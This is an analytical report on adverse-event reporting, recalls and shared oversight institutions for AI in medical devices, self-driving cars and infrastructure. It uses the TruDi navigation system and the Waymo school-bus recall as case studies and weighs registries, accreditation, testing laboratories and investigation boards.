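Babic and colleagues searched MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device reports, for 823 AI-enabled devices cleared from 2010 to 2023. They found 943 reports, about 91% of them describing malfunctions and 9% injuries. Two reports recorded deaths, but neither description suggested that the device was involved.

Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a home blood glucose meter, account for 63% of the reports. Babic and colleagues also say that fewer than five devices account for more than 98%, but the four largest product types in their breakdown make up only 82%. A product with many reports is not necessarily dangerous. Some of the glucose reports describe users' mistakes, such as using an expired test strip, and a diligent maker may report more. A platform that relays patients' alarms to staff had only two reports, but both were about failures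 to deliver an emergency alert.

Much of the basic information was missing:

| Field | Missing, AI-enabled devices | Missing, devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Place of the event | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The counts Babic and colleagues give for the second row work out to 65%, not 73%, which is still a large gap. An investigator who doesn't know the date may not be able to tell which software version was running. Makers often can't fill the gaps later. In one case, the glucose meter's maker wrote that it had tried to contact the user several times and received no reply.

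Reuters' February 2026 investigation, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices. Only 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The others could concern any part of the device. Even a report that seems to blame the AI may be wrong. At least 16 claimed that Medtronic's heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16, that the device had missed only one abnormal rhythm, and that no patient was harmed.

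*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites a study of 266 reports on machine-learning devices, in which 16% described harm and only 4% described near misses. Near misses should be more common than injuries, so most of them probably go unreported.

The database also lacks a denominator, the number of times people used each device. Without it, nobody can turn 943 reports into a risk per patient. Researchers can get a denominator by reviewing every case in a sample. In one study that Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe, reviewers examined 1,469 encounters at 16 Kenyan clinics that used a language model. They judged its advice actively harmful in 115 encounters, or 7.8%, and found 67 of those recommendations in the final notes. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure and no serious adverse events linked to the tool. Harmful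 advice can evidently be fairly common without measurably increasing harm to patients, and a database of injuries would not record it.

Regulators also need staff to read the reports. Current and former FDA scientists told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in the agency's imaging and software unit left or lost their jobs in early 2025. The health department says the FDA applies the same rigorous standards as before and is still recruiting.

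### What recalls add

A recall is stronger evidence of a fault than a report, because the maker has acknowledged a problem and acted on it. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices with the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Makers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%) in 182 recall events, though one fault can produce several events if it affects several devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the events. At the end of the study, 108 events were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

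The study's best-known figure is that 43% of recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the share for all devices cleared through the 510(k) process. That is a share of recalls, and only 3.4% of the devices had a recall in their first year. The 43% may be inflated, because many of the devices were new and had not had time for a late recall. But the study's survival analysis, which allows for this, puts the risk of a recall within five years at 8.2%. About two fifths of that risk fell in the first year, so an early peak does seem real.

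Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, and devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push companies to launch too early. Another explanation is that large companies sell more units, so more people can find faults. The health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

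*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found adverse events for 5.2% of AI-enabled devices cleared up to July 2023 and recalls for 5.8%, both lower than the rates for other devices cleared through the 510(k) process. These lower rates are weak evidence that AI-enabled devices are safer, because software that only analyses images can't break inside a patient or cause an infection, and its typical errors rarely qualify for a report.

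*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough analysis so far, linked 903 devices to American reports in MAUDE and to safety notices that makers had issued in 18 European countries. Makers had recalled 43 of the devices, typically about 15 months after authorisation, and 22 of those 43 had no matching report or notice in either source. The study matched records by product and maker names, so it may have missed some, but the result suggests that public reports would have given no warning of many recalls.

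Devices with reported problems in use, such as staff using them in ways the maker did not expect, had about three times the hazard of recall. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.97 to 10.71, so the data are compatible with no association or a very large one. The researchers counted an association as evidence of higher risk if its probability was at least 80%, a lenient standard. Because the study had 43 recalls and more than 30 possible factors, its results are better for choosing what to investigate than for predicting which device will fail.

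*Regulatory insights from 27 years of artificial intelligence* reports that software changes contribute substantially to recalls of AI-enabled devices. Such changes are central to the next two cases, though the evidence that AI was at fault is much stronger in the second.

### The TruDi surgical navigation system

TruDi shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that the system now used machine learning. The new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon picks.

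Reuters found that the FDA had received eight reports on TruDi in the roughly three years before the change, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events since. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, and most of these cases allegedly involved wrong information about an instrument's position. One patient leaked fluid from around the brain, and a surgeon punctured the base of another patient's skull.

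Two patients each had a stroke after an injury to a carotid artery, which carries blood to the brain. Both are suing in Texas and allege that the AI contributed. One alleges that the product was "arguably safer" before the change. The other alleges that Acclarent accepted a target of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology and ignored a surgeon's warning about unresolved problems. Reuters could not verify these claims. According to the suits, the same surgeon, a paid consultant to Acclarent, performed both operations. The surgeon's lawyer declined to comment, citing patient privacy and the litigation.

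Acclarent denies the allegations and says in court filings that it distributed TruDi but did not design or manufacture it. Johnson & Johnson referred questions to Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024. Integra said the reports show only that surgeons were using a TruDi system when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between the system, its AI and any alleged injury.

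The rise in TruDi reports from fewer than three a year to about 25 is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that operations with TruDi became riskier. If the number of operations had also risen ninefold, the risk per operation would be about the same. Lawsuits and publicity can also prompt reports, and the FDA sometimes gets several reports of one event.

There is firmer evidence that the software had a location fault, though not that AI caused it. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) records that Acclarent began a recall in September 2023 because the screen could show the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong place. The recall covered 141 systems running certain software versions with certain curettes. The agency gave the cause as a "Software Design Change" and did not mention AI. Nothing in the record links the fault to either stroke.

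To find out whether the AI was responsible, an investigator would need to know which software version was used in each operation, whether the surgeon had the AI function switched on, where the system showed the instrument and where it actually was, and how many operations were performed with each version. The public reports do not include this information.

### Waymo and the school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), traces the problem to an August software release that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. The cars already had a feature for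 getting out of the way of buses. After the release, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car would then move on.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo widely installs the August release |
| 22 September | First known case |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation, after a media report of an incident in Atlanta |
| 30 October | Waymo decides on an urgent fix |
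| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall, which covers the fix it has already installed |
| 9 November 2026 | NHTSA announces a review of whether the fix worked |

Waymo had two advantages that makers of medical devices usually lack. It owned every car and knew which software each was running, so it could find the cause and update the whole fleet within eight weeks of the first known case. Outsiders could also see the fault. School buses in Austin, Texas, carry cameras that record passing vehicles, and the school district kept its own count. Without those cameras, the public might have learned much less, since federal rules require reports of certain crashes and Waymo says none of these incidents caused a crash.

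The violations continued after the fix. The district told regulators of five violations in November, after Waymo had assured it that updates were in place, though some of those cars may not yet have had the new software. Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) reports a 20th citation on 1 December, two weeks after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Ekbatani's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026) reports that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January.

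At least one later violation had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board, describes how a car stopped for a bus on 12 January and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. The recall could not have prevented this mistake because it dealt with how the car's software interpreted blocked buses.

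The district repeatedly asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when children travel to and from school. Waymo refused, saying it disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk. It told Axios that the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations (*Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). Five human drivers also passed the bus on 12 January, which gives the comparison some support, but Waymo has not published the rates that would let outsiders check it. The company also says its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do (Bloomberg Government, *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents*, 2025), but that figure is an average over all streets and is weak evidence about the few minutes when children are crossing in front of a bus.

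NHTSA's new review covers 2,895 vehicles. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the agency says most of the incidents happened after Waymo reported the fix complete. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March 2026. If that record holds, the problem may now be under control, but fixing it took several months longer than the recall report implied. The agency has not yet decided whether the original remedy was inadequate or the later incidents had other causes.

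### Getting people to report

Aviation has the best-known system for learning from events that hurt nobody. In autumn 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. Weeks later, on 1 December, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

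The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the reports in 1976. The system now receives around 100,000 a year. Its success seems to depend on four features:

- The reporter gains something. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Accidents and crimes do not qualify.
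- NASA removes names and other identifying details, and the FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone, with the same exceptions.
- Expert analysts can phone the reporter for missing details before they remove the name.
- NASA sends out alerts about urgent hazards and publishes a monthly newsletter, so pilots see that someone reads what they send.

Even this system can't measure how often events happen, because reporting is voluntary. No one can separate the system's effect from the effects of better aircraft and training either.

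ECRI runs the nearest equivalent for medical technology, a free and confidential reporting network that dates from 1972. In August 2026 it added a way to report AI errors and near misses. ECRI says its experts investigate every submission and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a hazard, they warn makers, hospitals and regulators. The network also accepts reports on tools that device law doesn't cover. Programs that write notes during patients' visits generally fall into this group, and they were the AI tools that respondents to ECRI's survey encountered most often.

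In the same survey, 9% of respondents said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. Most respondents were managers responsible for quality, safety or compliance, so the figure can't be read as an error rate. ECRI shares two advantages with aviation's reporting system, independence and expert follow-up, but it can't offer immunity from punishment or make a company hand over its logs. Its AI reporting route is too new to know whether it will prevent harm.

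Mandatory reports go to a regulator that can order action, but companies tend to send little beyond what the legal definition requires. Confidential reports bring out more near misses and embarrassing mistakes. Public reports put pressure on a company, as the Austin school district's did, but favour events that are easy to film or describe. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) discusses systems that take reports from both mandated and voluntary reporters, and a combination makes sense for AI in hospitals and infrastructure too.

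Confidential reporting is harder for AI than for aviation. NASA can warn pilots about a confusing instruction without naming an airline, but a hospital needs to know which AI product, version and settings were involved in an incident. A useful reporting system would therefore name the software but not the reporter or the hospital. This is difficult when only one hospital uses a particular configuration, because describing the configuration could identify the hospital.

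On the North American grid, NERC shares lessons from equipment and software failures by publishing short accounts that don't name the companies involved. Engineers elsewhere can then check whether they have the same equipment. NERC could treat AI faults the same way, but the utility would have to keep a record of the model's version, inputs and outputs, because a wrong recommendation leaves no broken part to examine.

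## Which shared institutions can sustain oversight for years?

A single hospital or utility sees too few cases to detect a decline in an AI system's performance quickly. The system's maker sees more, but it profits from favourable findings. Many monitoring projects also run on a grant or contract that ends years before anyone switches the system off. An institution that serves many operators could help if it had data from live use, independence from makers, expertise, some power to make others act, and lasting funding.

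Pooling data helps most with the shortage of cases. The small hospital in the earlier example needed 345 days to detect a fall in sensitivity. Thirty such hospitals using the same product would need 12 days if they pooled their data. Detecting the same fall in a group that makes up a tenth of their patients would take about four months instead of more than nine years.

Each form of institution that people have tried or proposed is weak somewhere:

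| Form | Data | Independence from makers | Expertise | Power | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared surveillance | Live results from members | Usually good | High | None of its own | Contracts or members' fees |
| Accreditation | A site's own records | Good, but sites pay for it | Needs trained reviewers | Can refuse a certificate | Sites' fees |
| Testing laboratory | Stored cases | Depends on who owns it | High | None | Unsettled |
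| Conditional adoption | Whatever the makers agree to collect | Partial | High | Can withdraw a recommendation | Public, for a fixed period |
| Investigation board | Everything about one event | Good | High, but short of AI specialists | Can demand evidence, not changes | Public budget |

A shared institution may have to give up some independence to get good access to data. Imaging Technology News' *Healthcare Systems, Aidoc Create Diagnostic AI Consortium* (2026) reports that twelve US health systems have joined with Aidoc, a maker of imaging AI, to share evidence and lessons about governance. Aidoc can supply details of its models that an outsider would struggle to get. The value of the evidence will depend on whether the hospitals can publish results that hurt Aidoc's sales.

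### Shared surveillance

ECRI, the nonprofit that runs the reporting network for AI errors, announced on 3 December 2026 that the FDA had hired it to track how AI-enabled devices perform in US hospitals. According to ECRI (2026), it will recruit hospitals for an advisory group until March 2027, analyse 12 months of data from them, and publish the results on a website with dashboards. It will also test selected devices in its own laboratory. Comparing the laboratory and hospital results could help explain why a device performs poorly. If it does well in the laboratory but badly at one hospital, the cause probably lies in that hospital's patients, data or workflow.

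This is still a plan. If the 12 months begin after recruitment ends, the full results can't appear before spring 2028. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, did not disclose the contract's value or name any hospitals when he described the work in November, Health Data Management reports. The announcement doesn't mention any requirement for makers to cooperate or any performance threshold at which the FDA would act. Hospitals that volunteer are likely to be those that already have the staff to monitor AI, so the dashboards may provide little information about the small and rural hospitals that need help most.

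The American College of Radiology, the main professional body for US radiologists, launched a shared registry called Assess-AI in November 2024. Hospitals send it the AI's outputs and the radiologists' reports, with patients' identities removed. A language model extracts the diagnosis from each report, and the registry measures how often the AI agreed with it (American College of Radiology, 2026). The registry covers 12 uses, including the detection of brain bleeds, blood clots in the lungs and misplaced tubes. Each hospital can compare its results with national figures and investigate disagreements on its own computers.

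The method takes little extra work because the reports already exist, but a serious weakness is that the radiologist may have seen the AI's output before writing the report. Suppose 100 patients have a bleed and the AI flags 80. Radiologists confirm those 80 and find 39% of the other 20, the same share of AI misses that the British breast-screening readers found when they worked with AI prompts. The reports then list 88 bleeds, and the AI's sensitivity appears to be 91% when it is really 80%. If the radiologists instead found 71% of the other 20, as those readers did without prompts, the sensitivity would appear to be 85%. A registry could reduce the error by having someone reread a random sample of scans without the AI.

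Participation in the registry was low at the last available count, with four health systems fully live and dozens more joining, according to Radiology Business' undated article *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*. Growth should be easier than for a new organisation because thousands of imaging facilities already send data to the college's other registries, as AHRA, an association of imaging managers, points out. However, the registry's national dashboard combines all vendors' data, so a hospital can't use it to find out which of two products is failing. Published cases in which the registry caught a failing product are hard to find.

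*PRECISE-AI* describes a research programme funded by ARPA-H, a US government agency that backs high-risk health research. The programme aims to develop tools that would extract ground truth from patients' records, detect a decline in a model's performance, find its cause and correct the model without human oversight. A separate team would verify the results. Automatic correction is the riskiest part, because nobody would check for a broken data feed before the model was retrained.

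Bidders had to choose two clinical uses and test each at three sites in the first phase, then add two more uses in the second, according to ARPA-H's *PRECISE-AI Frequently Asked Questions*. The agency told them to budget for three years from an assumed start in July 2025. No results seem to have appeared yet. Even if the tools work, another funder will have to pay to run them after about 2028.

#### An earlier promise

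In 2012 Congress told the FDA to extend the active surveillance system it was building for drugs to medical devices. The system searches insurance claims and health records for signs of harm instead of waiting for reports. In 2016 the FDA funded a coordinating centre, NESTcc. Seven years later, NESTcc announced that it had chosen the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton to help design and build the device surveillance system. Examples of that system's results leading to a device being corrected are hard to find.

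The drug system was built faster partly because an insurance claim for a prescription carries a code that identifies the exact product, whereas a claim for an operation usually doesn't identify the model of the implant. The problem is worse for AI, because a hospital's records may not show that an AI system processed a patient's scan, let alone which version. ECRI has a narrower task and can ask its hospitals to log versions from the start, so it could well do better. But the history is a good reason to judge the project by how many hospitals send data and what faults it finds, and to give little credit for the announcement.

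### Accreditation

On 1 December 2026, the American College of Radiology announced an accreditation programme for facilities that use AI. Ten pilot sites will start in early 2027. Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026) lists what the programme will assess: governance, security and privacy, technical integration, local testing before use, staff training and continuous monitoring. Sites must also keep an inventory of their AI tools. The programme covers some tools that are not legally medical devices, which is useful because the FDA doesn't check those.

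Accreditation should be a stricter test than the college's existing recognition scheme, ARCH-AI, in which sites attest that they follow good practice. Radiology Business reported that 22 health systems with 965 facilities had joined ARCH-AI. Accreditation needs people to inspect the evidence, and Radiology Business' *American College of Radiology to launch AI accreditation program* describes the supply of qualified peer reviewers as a condition for starting.

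The college is independent of makers, but it represents radiologists, whose work AI may change. It also runs a registry that is an obvious way for a site to meet the monitoring requirement, so accepting equivalent monitoring from other suppliers would be sensible.

Voluntary schemes tend to stall. Shawn Griffin, who runs the health accreditor URAC, told Fierce Healthcare that organisations are unlikely to seek accreditation unless regulators require it, and regulators are unlikely to require it while few organisations have it. URAC launched an AI accreditation in September 2025, and about ten organisations soon signed up. The first three earned it in August 2026. More than 20 states have asked URAC about the scheme. Griffin points to the Affordable Care Act, which requires accreditation for health plans sold on its insurance exchanges.

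Imaging has closer precedents. Under a 2008 law, Medicare pays for CT and MRI scans at clinics outside hospitals only if the clinic is accredited. RadSite, one of the accreditors Medicare recognises, says more than 350 insurers and other payers recognise it too. Mammography rules are stricter, since a US clinic can't lawfully offer mammograms without a certificate that depends on accreditation. Congress or a large insurer could treat AI monitoring the same way, but doing so before the pilots finish would make hospitals pay for a set of checks that nobody has shown to improve accuracy.

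### Testing laboratories

In late 2023 leaders of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), the industry group that later worked with the Joint Commission, proposed a national network of laboratories to test medical AI. The laboratories would evaluate models before release, during installation and in use. They would follow common standards and publish their results, according to CHAI's *Building Trust in Health AI*. At one point CHAI envisaged about 30 laboratories across the country, to cover different kinds of patients.

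Opponents of the AI assurance laboratories objected to who would run them. CHAI's leadership included people from Google, Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, and critics such as the investment firm a16z argued that the laboratory network would let large companies decide which startups reached the market. In July 2024 the AI Healthcare Working Group (2024) complained to the US government about laboratories set up by a group led by "the nation's largest data aggregators". Fox reports in *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs* that four Republican members of Congress asked the health department to withdraw its support.

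CHAI replied that small companies could join and influence the standards. Its chief executive, Brian Anderson, told Reader (2024) that CHAI would be a failure if only academic institutions and big technology companies led it, and the group planned to charge smaller members less. CHAI later stressed that its 3,000 members included startups and smaller providers.

The Trump administration sided with the critics. In October 2025 the deputy health secretary, Jim O'Neill, and the FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, wrote that they would not make taxpayers fund such laboratories or let any private group act as a regulator with implied government backing. O'Neill called CHAI a potential "cartel" and said "They don't speak for us" (Becker's Hospital Review, *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition*). Anderson replied that CHAI brings people together to develop good practice and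 is not a regulator. *Federal pushback on CHAI exposes rifts over who should set healthcare AI* (Moura, 2025) summarises the dispute.

The critics raised a valid concern about conflicts of interest. A university hospital that builds its own models, or owns shares in companies that do, shouldn't test competing models without strong safeguards. Membership numbers don't remove these conflicts, and neither would abolishing the laboratories, because makers would then test their own products. A better remedy would be to bar each laboratory from testing products in which its owner has a stake, and to let any maker appeal to a second laboratory.

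Politics was only part of the reason the plan failed. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* reports that CHAI had dropped it by early 2025, months before the officials' attack. In October 2024, about 80 people from member organisations were still discussing who the customers would be and who would pay. Anderson now calls the idea a misstep, because hospitals cared more about monitoring the tools they already had than about testing new ones before buying them. One of the best-resourced hospitals in the country told him that overseeing a handful of models cost it millions of dollars a year.

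CHAI turned to partnerships with companies that sell monitoring software, including Signal 1, which helps run CHARTwatch. Some startups share revenue with CHAI instead of paying a membership fee, so CHAI now has a financial interest in the companies it presents as trusted partners. In February 2026, it asked them to stop calling themselves CHAI-certified.

Smaller laboratories have a better chance. The American Heart Association is working on one for heart disease. University of Maryland researchers have a $750,000 FDA-funded contract to build a test bed for AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs, using nearly 6,000 patient records and public data. Holland (2026) reports in *UMD Computer Scientists Receive 2 Federal Awards* that the researchers will deliberately stress the models to see where they fail. If a tenth of those patients have a clot, the roughly 600 cases are enough to measure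 a sensitivity of 90% to within about 2.4 percentage points. But the test can't show how a model will perform with another hospital's scanner next year, so a laboratory can supplement a hospital's monitoring but not replace it.

### Using a tool while the evidence comes in

England is trying another approach with AI that looks for prostate cancer on MRI scans. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments and technologies to use. Patient Safety Learning's *AI tools could spot prostate cancer more accurately, says NICE* (2026) reports that NICE's draft guidance in October 2026 said NHS hospitals could use five such tools to highlight suspicious areas. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect prostate cancer on MRI* explains that this process allows conditional use of a tool that meets a national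 need but lacks enough evidence for wider use. *UK NHS Pauses Full Prostate AI Rollout* (Yesil, 2026), a physician's blog post, says the evidence period lasts two years and the AI may act only as a second reader.

NICE had planned to publish the final guidance on 12 November, but in December Healthcare Today's *NICE recommends AI tools to help spot prostate cancer* (2026) still described a draft.

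This arrangement lets hospitals learn how the tools perform on their own patients while a radiologist still reads every scan. NICE can also change its advice when the period ends, which gives makers a reason to deliver the evidence. Its supervision is fairly light, though. In a plan for another technology, NICE said it would contact the companies within six months to confirm they had agreements to generate evidence, and then once a year.

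Two years may also be too short to answer the most important question, which is what share of cancers the tools detect. A man whose scan looks clear often doesn't have a biopsy, so a cancer that both the AI and the radiologist missed may not be found for years. In two years, researchers can measure whether the tools save reading time and how many extra biopsies they cause, but they can't reliably estimate sensitivity unless some men with clear scans have biopsies or are followed for longer.

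The NHS chose to test AI in a trial before using it routinely in breast screening. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* describes a £10 million study of nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites over three years. Two specialists now check each mammogram, and the trial tests whether one specialist assisted by AI is enough for most of them. The extra caution makes sense because removing a human reader takes away a safeguard, unlike adding a second reader. The drawback of waiting is that the makers may have replaced the tested versions by the time the results are available.

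Neither approach provides for oversight in the years that follow. NICE could extend oversight beyond the two-year project by making its final recommendation depend on hospitals sending results to a permanent registry.

### Investigating single failures

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but does not regulate the companies involved. It can demand documents and testimony. Aircraft makers and airlines contribute technical knowledge, but the board decides the probable cause and publishes its findings. It can only recommend changes, but the Department of Transportation must reply within 90 days. US law also keeps the board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, which helps investigations focus on prevention.

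The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has proposed a similar national board for algorithms. Such a board could help in cases like the disputed injuries with the TruDi surgical system, where the public reports leave out the details needed to settle the cause. An investigator with legal powers could demand those details, and would have no product to defend or earlier approval to justify. Investigators may also find causes outside the software. The NTSB, for example, found that a remote worker had wrongly told a Waymo car that no school bus was loading.

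There are good arguments against a separate AI board. Its investigators would need to understand surgery, aircraft and power grids as well as software. Major accident investigations often take a year or more, and the developer may change the model several times in that period. A board would investigate events that people notice, so it would miss a gradual decline in performance unless it had the same pooled data as a registry.

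Adding AI specialists to existing boards and filling the gaps between them would probably be better. The largest gap in the United States is medicine, which has no national investigation board. A bill introduced in Congress in 2022 would have created one for patient safety. In 2023, England set up an independent body to investigate healthcare failures, but within two years the government announced plans to move it into the regulator that inspects hospitals. The move could save money, but the body might then hesitate to criticise the regulator.

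An independent board also depends on its budget. The US Chemical Safety Board investigates accidents at chemical plants, and the White House's budget proposal for 2026 would have closed it.

### What could work for infrastructure

Infrastructure operators have stronger reasons than hospitals to keep data to themselves. Details of a control system could help an attacker, forecasts can reveal a company's position in the electricity market, and a record of errors could lead to fines. Public dashboards like the ones ECRI plans are therefore unlikely to attract many utilities.

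An industry body that keeps its ratings private has a better record. US nuclear companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Its teams inspect every commercial plant and share lessons among the members. The industry's mutual insurer charges more for plants with poor ratings. Because the ratings are private, the public can't check whether the institute is too lenient. Its members also run similar equipment and know that an accident at one plant could threaten all the others, which is less true of water companies.

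Utilities could start by sharing only a little data. For a model that predicts equipment faults, each could tell a trusted body the product's version, how many warnings it gave, how many were confirmed by inspection and how many faults it missed, without naming a site. Thirty utilities with five dangerous faults a year each could collect the 69 cases in the earlier example in less than six months, instead of the 14 years one utility would need alone, if their equipment is similar enough to compare.

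Testing laboratories would also suit critical infrastructure, because they can test AI systems on simulated plants and old data. Small water utilities can't test a product themselves, so a published laboratory report may be the most practical help for them. Transport already has investigation boards. Conditional adoption is harder to copy, since no body like NICE advises all utilities on what to buy. However, a state commission could approve the cost of an AI system for two years and extend the approval only if the utility reports the system's errors.

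### Who keeps paying?

NERC, which writes the reliability standards for the North American grid, gets most of its budget from charges on electricity suppliers, which pass them on to customers. Most AI projects lack this kind of funding, which continues whether or not a particular project has political support in Washington.

A similar charge on medical AI need not be large. The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI-enabled devices, so an annual fee of $10,000 for each would raise about $16 million. A flat fee would be hard on a small company with one product, so a charge based on use would be fairer. Device makers already pay the FDA fees under a programme that Congress renews every five years. The current programme ends in September 2027, and its renewal is an obvious opportunity to add the charge.

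Insurers could also make payment depend on reporting. In 2012 Medicare began covering a new method of replacing heart valves through a blood vessel, but only at hospitals that entered their patients in a national registry. Hospitals joined to get paid. The same approach would work for AI tools that insurers pay for separately, but much hospital AI has no separate payment. For those tools, insurers would have to attach the condition to payment for the scan or the hospital stay.

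Purchasing contracts can do some of the same work without a new law, especially if many hospitals or utilities buy together. Useful terms include:

- a right to send the AI's outputs, version numbers and confirmed outcomes to a registry, and to publish the results
- a duty on the maker to supply the logs in a format that the registry can read
- a share of the price set aside for monitoring, for as long as the system runs
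- a right to suspend payment if the maker won't investigate a decline
- a fund or insurance policy that pays for several months of continued service if the maker fails

The last term deals with how to pay engineers and server bills while customers move to another product, a problem that access to the code doesn't solve. If that costs $20,000 for each of 200 hospitals, the maker needs $4 million when it has run out of money. Few startups could set that aside, so a shared insurance fund would be more realistic.

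Shared institutions need plans for their own failure. If ECRI's contract ended after the first year of data, its dashboards could stay online with figures for old versions of the devices. A funder should require the institution to label every result with its date and the device version, and to name another body that would take over the data.
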